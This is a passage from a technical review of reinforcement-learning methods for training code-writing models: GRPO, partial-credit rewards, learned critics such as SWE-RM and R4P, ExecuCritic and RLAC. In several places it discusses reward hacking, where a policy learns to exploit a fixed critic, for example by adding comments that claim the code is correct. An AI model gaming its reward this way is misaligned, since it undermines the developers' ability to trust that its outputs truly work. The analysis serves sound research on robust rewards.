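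In this method, a fail verdict removes a rollout from the training set but does not make similar rollouts less likely. The removed rollouts come mostly from the hardest tasks, which Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, consider the most informative. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of handling failed rollouts. Leaving them out raised the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points. Keeping them raised it by 3.7 points when a critic marked the wrong steps, so that the policy read those steps without learning to imitate them.

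Preference training makes direct use of failures. It takes a passing and a failing rollout for the same task and trains the policy to favour the first. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common version, training increases this margin:

margin = β × [log(π(pass) / π₀(pass)) − log(π(fail) / π₀(fail))]

Here π is the probability that the current policy assigns to a rollout, π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The margin grows when the passing rollout gains probability relative to the failing one.

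*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods with GRPO on 5,274 programs, each with a single-line bug. The table shows the share of held-out programs that each model repaired.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| Preference pairs | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 63.9% |

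The ranking makes sense, since preference pairs use failures and GRPO uses fresh failures from the current policy. However, the comparison does not isolate the use of verdicts, because the untrained model wrote all the rollouts for the two simpler methods in advance, and Zhan and colleagues also ranked those rollouts by how precise the edits were.

Developers often fine-tune a model before applying reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), fine-tuning raised an agent's first-attempt success rate on 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified issues from 31.9% to 35.2%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward based only on correctness, then raised it to 39.6%.

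### GRPO step by step

GRPO converts the verdicts on a group of rollouts into one number per rollout, called the advantage. Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for a task and two of them pass.

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for the same task. Here G is 8.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, in this case two 1s and six 0s.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25. Each pass now has 0.75 and each fail −0.25.
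4. It divides these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58.
5. It changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If p is the share of the group that passes, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) does. The advantages in the example would then be +1.62 and −0.54.

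| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Sum of all advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The same program can therefore affect training very differently. In a group of eight, a correct program's advantage is seven times as large when it is the only one to pass as when seven pass.

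GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas CodeRL's critic estimated a weight for each token. GRPO's updates therefore do not isolate the line that caused a failure. If the same import line appears in both passing and failing rollouts, the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it largely cancel out. Over many groups, training raises the probability of whatever the passing rollouts have in common and the failing ones lack.

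Step 5 usually includes a safeguard called clipping. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so training often makes several updates from one batch, and the policy moves away from the version that generated the rollouts. Clipping compares a rollout's current probability with its probability when it was generated. With a typical limit of 20%, a pass verdict stops raising a rollout's probability once the rollout is 20% more likely than when it was generated. Many systems also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

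Researchers disagree about step 4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the rewards are equal. A group with one pass in eight has 66% of the total weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. RLOO also leaves it out and compares each reward with the average reward of the other rollouts, which would give 0.86 and −0.29 in the example. The choice between GRPO and RLOO made little difference when Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method on pass-or-fail rewards. The model solved 40.6% of held-out problems after GRPO and 41.0% after RLOO.

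All the passing rollouts in a group get the same advantage, even if one changes a single line and another rewrites the whole function. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues edited 13.8 lines per repair, compared with 8.7 after preference training, although every bug was on one line. It also changed correct code more often, leaving 19.3% of bug-free programs unchanged when asked to fix them, down from 30.6% before training. Every training program contained a bug, so the model never earned a reward for leaving a program unchanged. Adding correct programs to the training set, with a reward for not changing them, raised the share left unchanged to 73.7% but lowered the share of buggy programs repaired from 55.1% to 50.6%.

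### Groups in which every verdict is the same

The policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, because each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Generating and checking such a group still takes as much compute as any other.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − s)^G − s^G

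The second term is the chance that every rollout fails, and the third is the chance that every rollout passes.

| Success rate on the task | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the policy solves 98% of the time gives as few mixed groups as one it solves 2% of the time. The table also shows why fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps. If fine-tuning raises the success rate on a hard task from 2% to 10%, groups of eight are almost four times as likely to be mixed.

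Uniform groups are common. Koyluoglu had an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters attempt a set of Python problems eight times each, and all eight attempts received the same reward on 68% of the problems. Too many easy tasks can be as wasteful as too many hard ones. In one training run by Zhan and colleagues, all the rollouts passed in 51% of the groups and all failed in 14%, so pass-or-fail rewards alone would have provided a signal in only 35%.

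### What the remedies cost

Larger groups are the simplest remedy, but they require more rollouts per task. They also help less than the formula for a single task suggests, because many tasks have a success rate very close to 0 or 1. On a set of mathematics problems, Koyluoglu found that 62% of groups were uniform with 4 rollouts each, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

The DAPO method drops uniform groups and samples new tasks until the batch is full. Uniform groups already have zero advantages, so the gain comes from the mixed groups that replace them. But the policy must finish every rollout before the training program can identify which groups to drop. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) says this takes a lot of computation. The burden would be especially heavy for repository work, where each rollout takes much longer.

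Other methods try to choose suitable tasks before generating anything. A designer can remove tasks that are too easy or too hard before training starts, or order the tasks from easy to hard, but a fixed selection becomes outdated as the policy improves. Koyluoglu's curriculum sorts tasks into nine bins by how many times the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. Throughout training, it estimates how much the rewards in each bin vary, draws mainly from the bins with the most variation, and occasionally samples the others in case their variation has changed.

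The table compares four approaches on the mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per task. The untrained model had an accuracy of 37.54%.

| Choice of tasks | Accuracy after training | Rollouts generated per step | Uniform groups among those used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.24% | 64 | 46% |
| Filtered once, before training | 41.22% | 64 | 18% |
| Koyluoglu's curriculum | 42.25% | 64 | 11% |
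| Dropping and refilling (DAPO) | 42.51% | 137 | 0% |

Each accuracy is an average of two runs, and single runs vary by about 0.8 points, so the middle rows are hard to rank. In the last two rows, DAPO reached about the same accuracy as the curriculum but generated more than twice as many rollouts.

The table leaves out the 303,760 rollouts used to sort the 37,970 problems for the curriculum. That is about 19 times as many as the 16,000 in one of these training runs. The curriculum is practical only if many runs share the sorted set or if a difficulty estimate that takes less compute works as well. It also includes almost none of the problems that the untrained model never solved, which make up about a third of the set.

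On the Python problems, where a program had to pass every test, the curriculum reduced the share of uniform groups from 63% to 23%. After 32,000 rollouts, the model solved 71.9% of held-out problems, compared with 70.6% after training on random tasks and 66.1% before training. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it scored slightly higher than the model trained on random tasks on one benchmark and slightly lower on the other.

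Having fewer uniform groups does not guarantee a better policy. Koyluoglu compared the curriculum with random choice in ten combinations of group size and number of tasks per step, and the share of uniform groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. One reason may be that avoiding uniform groups can narrow the range of tasks. The curriculum did worse than random choice only in settings with four tasks per step, where most tasks came from two or three bins.

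In the mathematics experiments, training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. A trained model solved about 36 of 500 held-out problems that the untrained one had failed in all 16 attempts, but two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of the 36 were luck.

A second score can rank the rollouts within a uniform group. Zhan and colleagues added one that rewards precise edits, based on how many of the bugs a rollout repairs and what share of its edited lines were necessary. When all the rollouts pass, those with the smallest sufficient edits get a positive advantage. When all fail, a rollout that repairs one of two bugs scores higher than one that repairs neither. The share of groups without a signal fell from 65% to 39%. The 4-billion-parameter model repaired as many programs as with pass-or-fail rewards alone,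 but edited 3 lines per program instead of 13.8. The score requires a reference repair for every task and extra test runs to find out which edits were necessary.

### Rewarding the share of tests passed

An alternative to a pass-or-fail verdict is partial credit, which can distinguish between failing programs because they usually pass different numbers of tests. Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from partial credit in their May 2026 comparison, and they examined the training updates to find out why.

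The training set had 3,521 programming problems, and the test set had 403 newer ones. Each of the 768 training steps used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each. Training made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and it included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This leaves the reward as the only difference within each pair of runs.

| Model and method | One attempt, pass-or-fail | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, pass-or-fail | 16 attempts, share of tests |
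|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the first model and GRPO, the two rewards led to the same outcome, success or failure, on 97% of training problems. Two refinements did not help much either. Giving harder tests more weight gave scores of 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using partial credit for the first third of training and pass-or-fail rewards afterwards gave 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as using pass-or-fail rewards throughout.

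Too little variety in the rewards was not the problem, since 77.5% of the groups with unequal rewards had at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates moved the policy toward correct programs. They took 392 tasks on which every rollout had failed, made one small update with partial credit, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its probability hardly changed, but it clearly rose when they added a correct program to the group and made the same kind of update.

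Partial credit can reward the wrong program. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of eight failing programs, one passes 84% of the tests with an approach that can never work, six pass 40%, and one has the right approach but passes none because of a small mistake. GRPO would give the first program an advantage of about +2.07, the last about −1.93, and the other six almost zero. The policy would become more likely to write the unworkable program and less likely to write the one that needed only a small correction. With pass-or-fail rewards, all eight advantages would be zero.

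Li and colleagues found that 57% of the 392 tasks had a dead end with a positive advantage alongside a near-miss with a negative one. That figure depends on how DeepSeek-R1 classified the programs. With other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 21.5% to 42%, so the conflict does occur, but its frequency is uncertain.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, are more optimistic about partial credit. They agree that the raw share of tests passed is a poor reward, but they attribute this to the mix of tests. They count a test as easy if more than 80% of the attempts by their model, Qwen3-8B, pass it. On 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A program can therefore score above its group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without doing any better on the hard ones.

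VeRPO gives each test a weight that is higher if few rollouts pass it and lower if many other tests are about equally difficult. It adds the weighted score to a reward for passing the whole suite. On average over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards by 1.26 points when the model was trained with a single attempt per problem, and by 3.12 points when it could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. Its largest gain was on Codeforces contest problems with revisions, from 31.6% to 40.4%.

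Partial credit accounts for about 6 of the 9 points of that gain. When Wang and colleagues removed it from VeRPO and kept only the reward for a full pass, which also favours solutions found in fewer attempts, the Codeforces score was still 34.7%. The average gain was small in the single-attempt setting, which is the closest to that of Li and colleagues. The two studies are compatible if partial credit helps mainly when the policy can revise its work, and only when the reward corrects for the large number of easy tests.

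### Tests, static checks and text similarity

Some rewards don't require running the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write programs from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over many steps.

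All the models trained with GRPO on 1,438 hard Python problems, using one of these rewards:

- The test reward was the share of tests passed, so this study does not evaluate pass-or-fail rewards.
- The static-check reward was the score from Pylint, a program that looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style.
- The similarity reward compared the program's tokens and structure with those of a reference solution.
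- The syntax reward was 1 if Python could parse the program and 0 otherwise.
- The format reward was 1 if the answer contained any code that the checker could extract.

The table gives a simple average of each model's scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.1% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
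| Share of tests passed | 72.6% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.4% |
| Static checks | 70.0% | 71.2% | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Similarity | 69.9% | 71.1% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Syntax | 71.4% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 58.6% |
| Format | 70.4% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 56.6% |

Static checks had the highest average for three of the four models. For Seed-Coder, the lead over tests and similarity was only about 0.1 points, which is too small to be meaningful with one run per setting. The gains for the two diffusion models were larger. For Qwen2.5-Coder, tests were clearly better, and training with static checks made the model slightly worse.

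Static checks can compete with tests, which is surprising because Pylint has no information about what the program is supposed to do. On hard problems, many programs pass few or no tests, but their Pylint scores still vary, so GRPO has more differences to work with. The result also depends on how hard the training problems are. When Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on easy or medium problems instead, static checks still beat tests, but the averages were 53.1% and 52.5%, both below the untrained model's 53.9%.

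Similarity rewards lowered the average score for three of the four models. The worst drop was DiffuCoder's on LiveCodeBench, from 13.4% to 7.1%, and Dream-Coder's score on HumanEval fell from 70.1% to 64.0%. Resemblance to a reference solution is a poor guide to correctness, as with the two list functions. But the reward gave Seed-Coder its best result on MBPP+, 73.0%, up from 71.2% before training.

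The main argument for rewards that do not run the code is that they save training time. For the two left-to-right models, training with tests took about twice as long as training with the syntax or format reward, while static checks added little time. Repository tests are far slower, and Masud and colleagues describe SWE-RL, a system that rewards patches for their similarity to the reference fix instead of running tests. The results of Ouyang and colleagues come from short problems, so they do not show whether the time saved justifies skipping tests for repositories.

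Adding several rewards together can be worse than using one. DiffuCoder averaged 46.4% when trained on the sum of the format and test rewards, and 52.2% when trained on the test reward alone. When rewards for format, syntax, static checks and tests were introduced in stages, it averaged 54.0%, about the same as with no training.

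## Training on a critic's scores, alone and combined with tests

Most changes to software come without tests. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched 11,854 popular Python projects for pull requests that were small, clearly described and confined to Python files. Only 28% of those included tests. Even with tests, somebody has to build a sandbox for the project, which takes about seven minutes of human work per issue with a language model's help. A critic can reward a patch without tests or a sandbox. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates missing tests for coding agents, but those tests also need a sandbox.

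A critic's score is also finer-grained than a pass-or-fail verdict. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails its tests. Critic scores between 0 and 1 nearly always differ between rollouts, so nearly every group produces an update.

When all eight patches in a group are wrong, a critic still scores some higher than others, and training on those scores moves the policy toward the higher-scoring patches. A critic's scores can also depend on things that don't affect how code runs, such as a comment claiming that the code is correct, and training can make such comments more common. A test may be incomplete or unfair, but its result doesn't depend on how convincing the program looks.

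### Two critics that chose equally well

Researchers usually evaluate a critic by having it choose the best of several patches. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that this test poorly predicts how well the critic works as a reward. They trained two critics, A and B, on 20,000 agent sessions each. Choosing patches with critic A raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by 4.7 points, and critic B raised it by 4.5. When the scores were used as rewards, the policy trained with critic A improved steadily, while training with critic B became unstable and collapsed.

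Choosing a patch depends only on which one scores highest, whereas training uses the score of every rollout. Shum and colleagues therefore added two measures. One is AUC, which reflects the ranking of all the patches, not just the top one. The other is calibration error, which measures how far the scores are from the true chances of success. To compute it, they sort the patches into ten bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its patches that are correct:

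calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all patches in the band) × |average score − share correct|

Suppose a critic gives 100 patches a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.2. If 60 of the first hundred and 20 of the second are correct, the gaps between the score and the fraction correct are 0.3 and 0, and the calibration error is their average, 0.15.

A good reward needs both good calibration and a high AUC. If half of all patches are correct, a critic that scores every patch 0.5 has no calibration error, but its AUC is only 0.5 and the policy can learn nothing from it. A critic that gives every correct patch 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has a perfect AUC, but the 0.01 difference has little effect once a designer adds the score to another reward. Critic A's AUC was 0.095 higher than critic B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

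Because critic B was worse at both, the experiment cannot show which weakness caused the collapse. Calibration error also may not matter much in itself. Shum and colleagues derive its effect for a simple training rule that multiplies each update by the raw score. GRPO and its relatives use only the differences between scores within a group, so a critic whose scores are all 0.2 too high would produce the same advantages as a well-calibrated one. Calibration should matter more when the errors differ between rollouts on the same task, or when the score is added to a test result.

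### What SWE-RM learned from

SWE-RM is a critic with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It reads an agent's session and patch and computes its score the same way as the SWE-Gym critic. To train it, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 sessions by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 usable ones from roughly 170 projects. They used tests to label the sessions. They left out tasks that no session had solved, because those tasks often had unfair tests or incomplete descriptions.

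Training on more sessions improved the critic's choices up to about 25,000 sessions and only slightly after that, but calibration kept improving well past that point. A critic trained on 500 sessions had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

The mix of successes and failures also mattered. The table shows results on patches by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, with the amount of training data held constant. In the last column, the critic chose one of 32 patches per task.

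| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Chosen patch correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The ratio had little effect on which patches the critic chose but a large effect on its calibration. With patches by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the 1:4 critic chose slightly better than the 2:1 critic (71.8% against 71.0%), although its calibration error was more than twice as large. The 2:1 critic's advantage may come partly from the test data, since single attempts by the two models succeeded 51.6% and 67.0% of the time. A critic trained mostly on successes will tend to give high scores, which suits strong agents. Another ratio might be better for a policy that solves one task in five.

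Context length, the amount of text the critic can read at once, mattered because most sessions were too long for the smallest limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the critic could score only 12.5% of sessions, and its choices for Qwen3-Coder-Max were correct on 67.4% of tasks, hardly better than a single attempt. With 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of sessions and was correct on 73.0% of tasks. With 256,000, it could score all sessions and was correct on 74.4%.

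The finished SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 patches, the best result for an open model as of December 2025. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's sessions, the older SWE-Gym critic, which has a 32,000-token limit, had nearly the same AUC as SWE-RM (0.776 against 0.783). But its choices were correct on only 51.2% of tasks, against 62.0% for SWE-RM, and were no better than a single attempt. Much of the older critic's AUC may therefore come from recognising easy tasks.

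### Adding the score to the test result

Shum and colleagues then used SWE-RM to train a policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned on agent sessions. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole rollouts instead of single tokens, with 16 rollouts per task. If s is SWE-RM's score, the combined reward is

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests,
- s if it fails them,
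- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish.

A passing patch scores between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1, so the critic only affects the ranking among patches with the same test result.

| Benchmark | Tests and critic | Critic alone | Tests alone | Badly calibrated critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.8% | – | 51.8% | – |
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
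| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0% | 18.8% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

These results are for a mid-sized model in December 2025, and the comparison between columns matters more than the absolute scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward led by 15 tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each. Chance could explain that gap on one benchmark, but the combined reward also came first on the other four. Training on SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training on tests alone. Progress was faster early in training but weaker later, probably because SWE-RM's mistakes matter more once the model has made the easy gains.

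The badly calibrated critic was about as good at choosing patches, but the policies trained on its scores did far worse. Shum and colleagues had trained it on only 5,000 sessions, with two failures for every success. Its AUC was also lower, so, as with critic B, poor calibration may not be the main reason the policies did worse.

The formula can give a failing patch a large advantage when every patch in the group fails. Suppose SWE-RM scores eight failing patches at 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. These scores are correctly low, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them and gives the top patch an advantage of +1.67. When tests alone set the reward and two of eight patches pass, a correct patch gets only slightly more, +1.73.

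Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use a more cautious version of the same idea. The policy itself acts as the judge, comparing pairs of its own rollouts that have the same task and test result. It has access to the reference patch while judging but not while writing code. The comparisons rank the failing rollouts, which then get a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15 based on their rank. Those near the middle get neither, so that small differences don't affect the reward. Passing rollouts keep their reward of 1.

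After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on tests and the judge's bonuses solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% after training on tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points after 270 steps. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether any variation in the rewards would help by replacing the bonuses with random numbers in the same range. Random bonuses did not help: after 270 steps, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 30.9% with them, 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% with the judge's bonuses. The judge's preferences therefore carried useful information about failed attempts, even though the judge was no stronger than the model being trained. The gains are small, and the published error margins cover repeated evaluations of a trained model, not repeated training runs.

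### R4P, a critic as the only reward

Xu and colleagues went further in October 2025 and trained an agent without any test results. Their critic, R4P, is a 32-billion-parameter model that reads an issue and four candidate patches together, reasons about them, and lists the ones it considers correct, which may be all four or none. It needs no tests, reference patch or session log. To train R4P, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each issue in SWE-Gym, arranged these in groups of four, and rewarded R4P for the share of each group that it judged correctly.

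Seeing several patches together helps the critic because each one provides context for the others. When two patches edit the same line, the difference between them is easier to notice, and patches that edit different places show more of the project. Before any training, the underlying model judged 55.9% of patches correctly when it saw them one at a time and 61.9% when it saw them in groups of four. It also produced more false positives when it judged patches one at a time.

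After training, R4P correctly judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches by four other agents, compared with 71.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for GPT-5. Half of these patches were correct, so R4P's J was about 0.44. In one case, a patch to the web framework Django created a component before adapting the handler that the component receives. R4P passed the patch, and its output wrongly described the handler as adapted first.

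Despite such mistakes, R4P's verdicts were good enough to train on. Xu and colleagues built Mini-SE, an agent that can search and edit code but not run it, and gave it a reward of 1 or 0 based on R4P's verdict. Within 300 steps, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from about 16% to 26.2%, and the test results improved along with the reward. When R4P chose among 16 patches per task, the share solved was 32.8%. R4P took less than a second to judge each patch, while running the tests on reference patches took 50 seconds on average.

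Xu and colleagues compared the Mini-SE trained with R4P only with the untrained model, so their results don't show how much R4P's errors hurt training. They could have trained a second copy on test results, because the training issues came from R2E-Gym, which has tests. A run of 300 steps may also be too short for the policy to learn to exploit R4P's weaknesses. R4P stays fixed while the policy changes, and Xu and colleagues suggest recalibrating it from time to time on issues with good tests.

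A more recent critic is only slightly more accurate. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 119,000 sessions and tested it on 43,445 others. It recognised 85% of the successful sessions but only 64% of the failed ones, for a J of 0.49. Its J was 0.56 on tasks from SWE-rebench but just 0.19 on tasks from R2E-Gym, so it could be a useful reward on some sets of tasks and nearly useless on others. Hu and Chong leave its use in training to future work.

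A critic can also select examples for fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues at OpenHands do with theirs. This is safer because the selection happens once, so the policy cannot adapt to the critic over hundreds of updates.

### Weighting the critic by its agreement with the tests

A critic that ranks rollouts well on average can be badly wrong on particular tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which also uses a model's scores to rank answers that have the same verdict, measured AUC separately for each group of answers with mixed verdicts. The median was 0.92, but the mean was only 0.79, and about a fifth of the groups were at 0.7 or below. A critic's score with a fixed weight counts as much in those groups as in the others.

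Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, adjust the weight for each group. A coder and a critic share one underlying model, with a small set of additional weights for each. The coder writes eight programs, a sandbox tests them, and the critic writes a short diagnosis of each program followed by its probability of passing. Both then learn from the same eight programs. The critic learns to predict the test results, to score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and to name the type of failure. The coder's advantage is

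advantage = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is the usual GRPO advantage, calculated from the test results, and S is the same calculation applied to the critic's scores. ρ is the rank correlation between scores and test results within the group. It is high when the critic ranks the passing programs at the top and close to 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the test results. If the critic ranks failing programs above passing ones, ρ is negative and reverses the critic's scores.

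The table applies three rules to a hypothetical group in which two of eight rollouts pass and ρ is 0.77.

| Test result | Critic's score | Tests alone | SWE-RM's sum | ExecuCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.91 | +2.51 |
| Pass | 0.6 | +1.73 | +1.47 | +2.09 |
| Fail | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.15 | −0.37 |
| Fail | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.44 | −0.65 |
| Fail | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| Fail (three rollouts) | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.93 |

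Both combined rules give the smallest penalty to the failed rollout that the critic scored highest. If the critic's scores had been unrelated to the test results, the last column would have matched the tests-only column, but SWE-RM's sum would still have separated the rollouts by critic score.

In September 2026, Cao and He reported that an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% over six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% after training on tests alone. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository issues, the scores were 18.3% and 14.6%. The model matched the final accuracy of tests-only training in about 60% as many training steps. The gains held across three random seeds.

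In experiments that changed one part at a time, the average fell to 45.2% when the critic had no influence on the coder's training, and to 46.0% when ρ was fixed at 1, which gave the critic full weight even when it was wrong. Training the critic first and the coder afterwards gave 46.2%. The headline score also includes three rounds of help at test time. In each round, the critic ranks eight candidates, the sandbox runs the top three, and the critic's comments guide another attempt if all three fail. With only one round, the average was 46.9%.

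To measure the critic's reliability, Cao and He report an AUC of 0.73 and a rank correlation of 0.71 with the test results. On the same set of rollouts, an AUC of 0.73 normally corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.4, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.

### Letting the critic propose a test

In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads a program and proposes one input on which it expects the program to fail. A validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input. The program earns 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ, and the critic earns the opposite. The reward therefore comes from this comparison, not from the critic's opinion of the program. The policy, which writes the programs, and the critic both learn through DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts.

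One exercise asks for a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills the new area with empty pixels. The policy's program returned an empty canvas, losing the existing drawing. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which cannot reveal the fault. After training, it proposed enlarging a completely filled canvas.

The training problems had no reference solutions, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead used programs that a 7-billion-parameter model had written and that had passed the original tests. The table shows average scores on HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The learned reward model comes from AceCoder and stays fixed during training.

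| Source of reward | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Learned reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Fixed tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| RLAC | 53.2% | 56.6% |

RLAC beat fixed tests by less than a point, but it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to reward hacking. The scores alone can't confirm this, since a reward model that was simply inaccurate could have had the same effect.

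Their experiment with a frozen critic is better evidence that a policy adapts to a critic that stays the same. At the start, 42.3% of the frozen critic's proposed tests exposed a real error. After three rounds of training the policy, 33.9% did, and the tests had become minor variations of earlier ones. A critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. A falling rate could also mean that the policy was making fewer errors, but the policy trained against the frozen critic scored slightly lower on HumanEval, at 92.1% compared with 93.3%, a difference of two tasks.

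The validator has to be reliable. In a parallel experiment on writing biographies, training with random verdicts from the validator made the policy slightly less accurate. For code, the validator accepts any input on which the reference solution runs and gives a definite output. The critic could therefore propose an input that the task rules out, and a correct program would fail if it handled that input differently from the reference.

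### What each combination protects against

| Method | The critic misjudges a program | Every rollout fails | A wrong program passes the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding scores (SWE-RM) | A failing patch still cannot outrank a passing one | The critic alone sets the direction of the update | The program gets at least 1 |
| Weighting by agreement (ExecuCritic) | The critic loses weight in that group | The policy learns nothing | The program counts as correct, and a critic that rejects it loses weight |
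| Proposing tests (RLAC) | A false alarm has no effect if the outputs match, but a missed bug earns a pass | The policy learns nothing, for lack of a passing program to compare | The critic may find an input that exposes it |

Of the three methods, only adding scores produces an update when every rollout fails, but that update relies on critic scores that the tests cannot correct. The risk could be worth taking on hard tasks if the critic ranks failed attempts well. Weighting by agreement suits a critic that is still being trained or whose quality is uncertain, but only if the tests are sound. If the tests are weak, RLAC works better because its critic keeps searching for inputs that the original suite missed.

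No study has compared all three on the same policy and tasks. The closest comparison is Cao and He's run with ρ fixed at 1, which added the critic's scores with a constant weight and did 2.3 points worse than weighting by agreement. The critic in that run started out unreliable, whereas SWE-RM was fully trained before its scores were used to train the policy.

All three methods need tests or a reference solution for every training task, so they lose the critic's main advantage, which is that it can judge the many changes that have neither. Xu and colleagues instead propose using R4P to reward patches for ordinary issues and reserving good test suites for difficult ones.

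## What mistaken verdicts do to training

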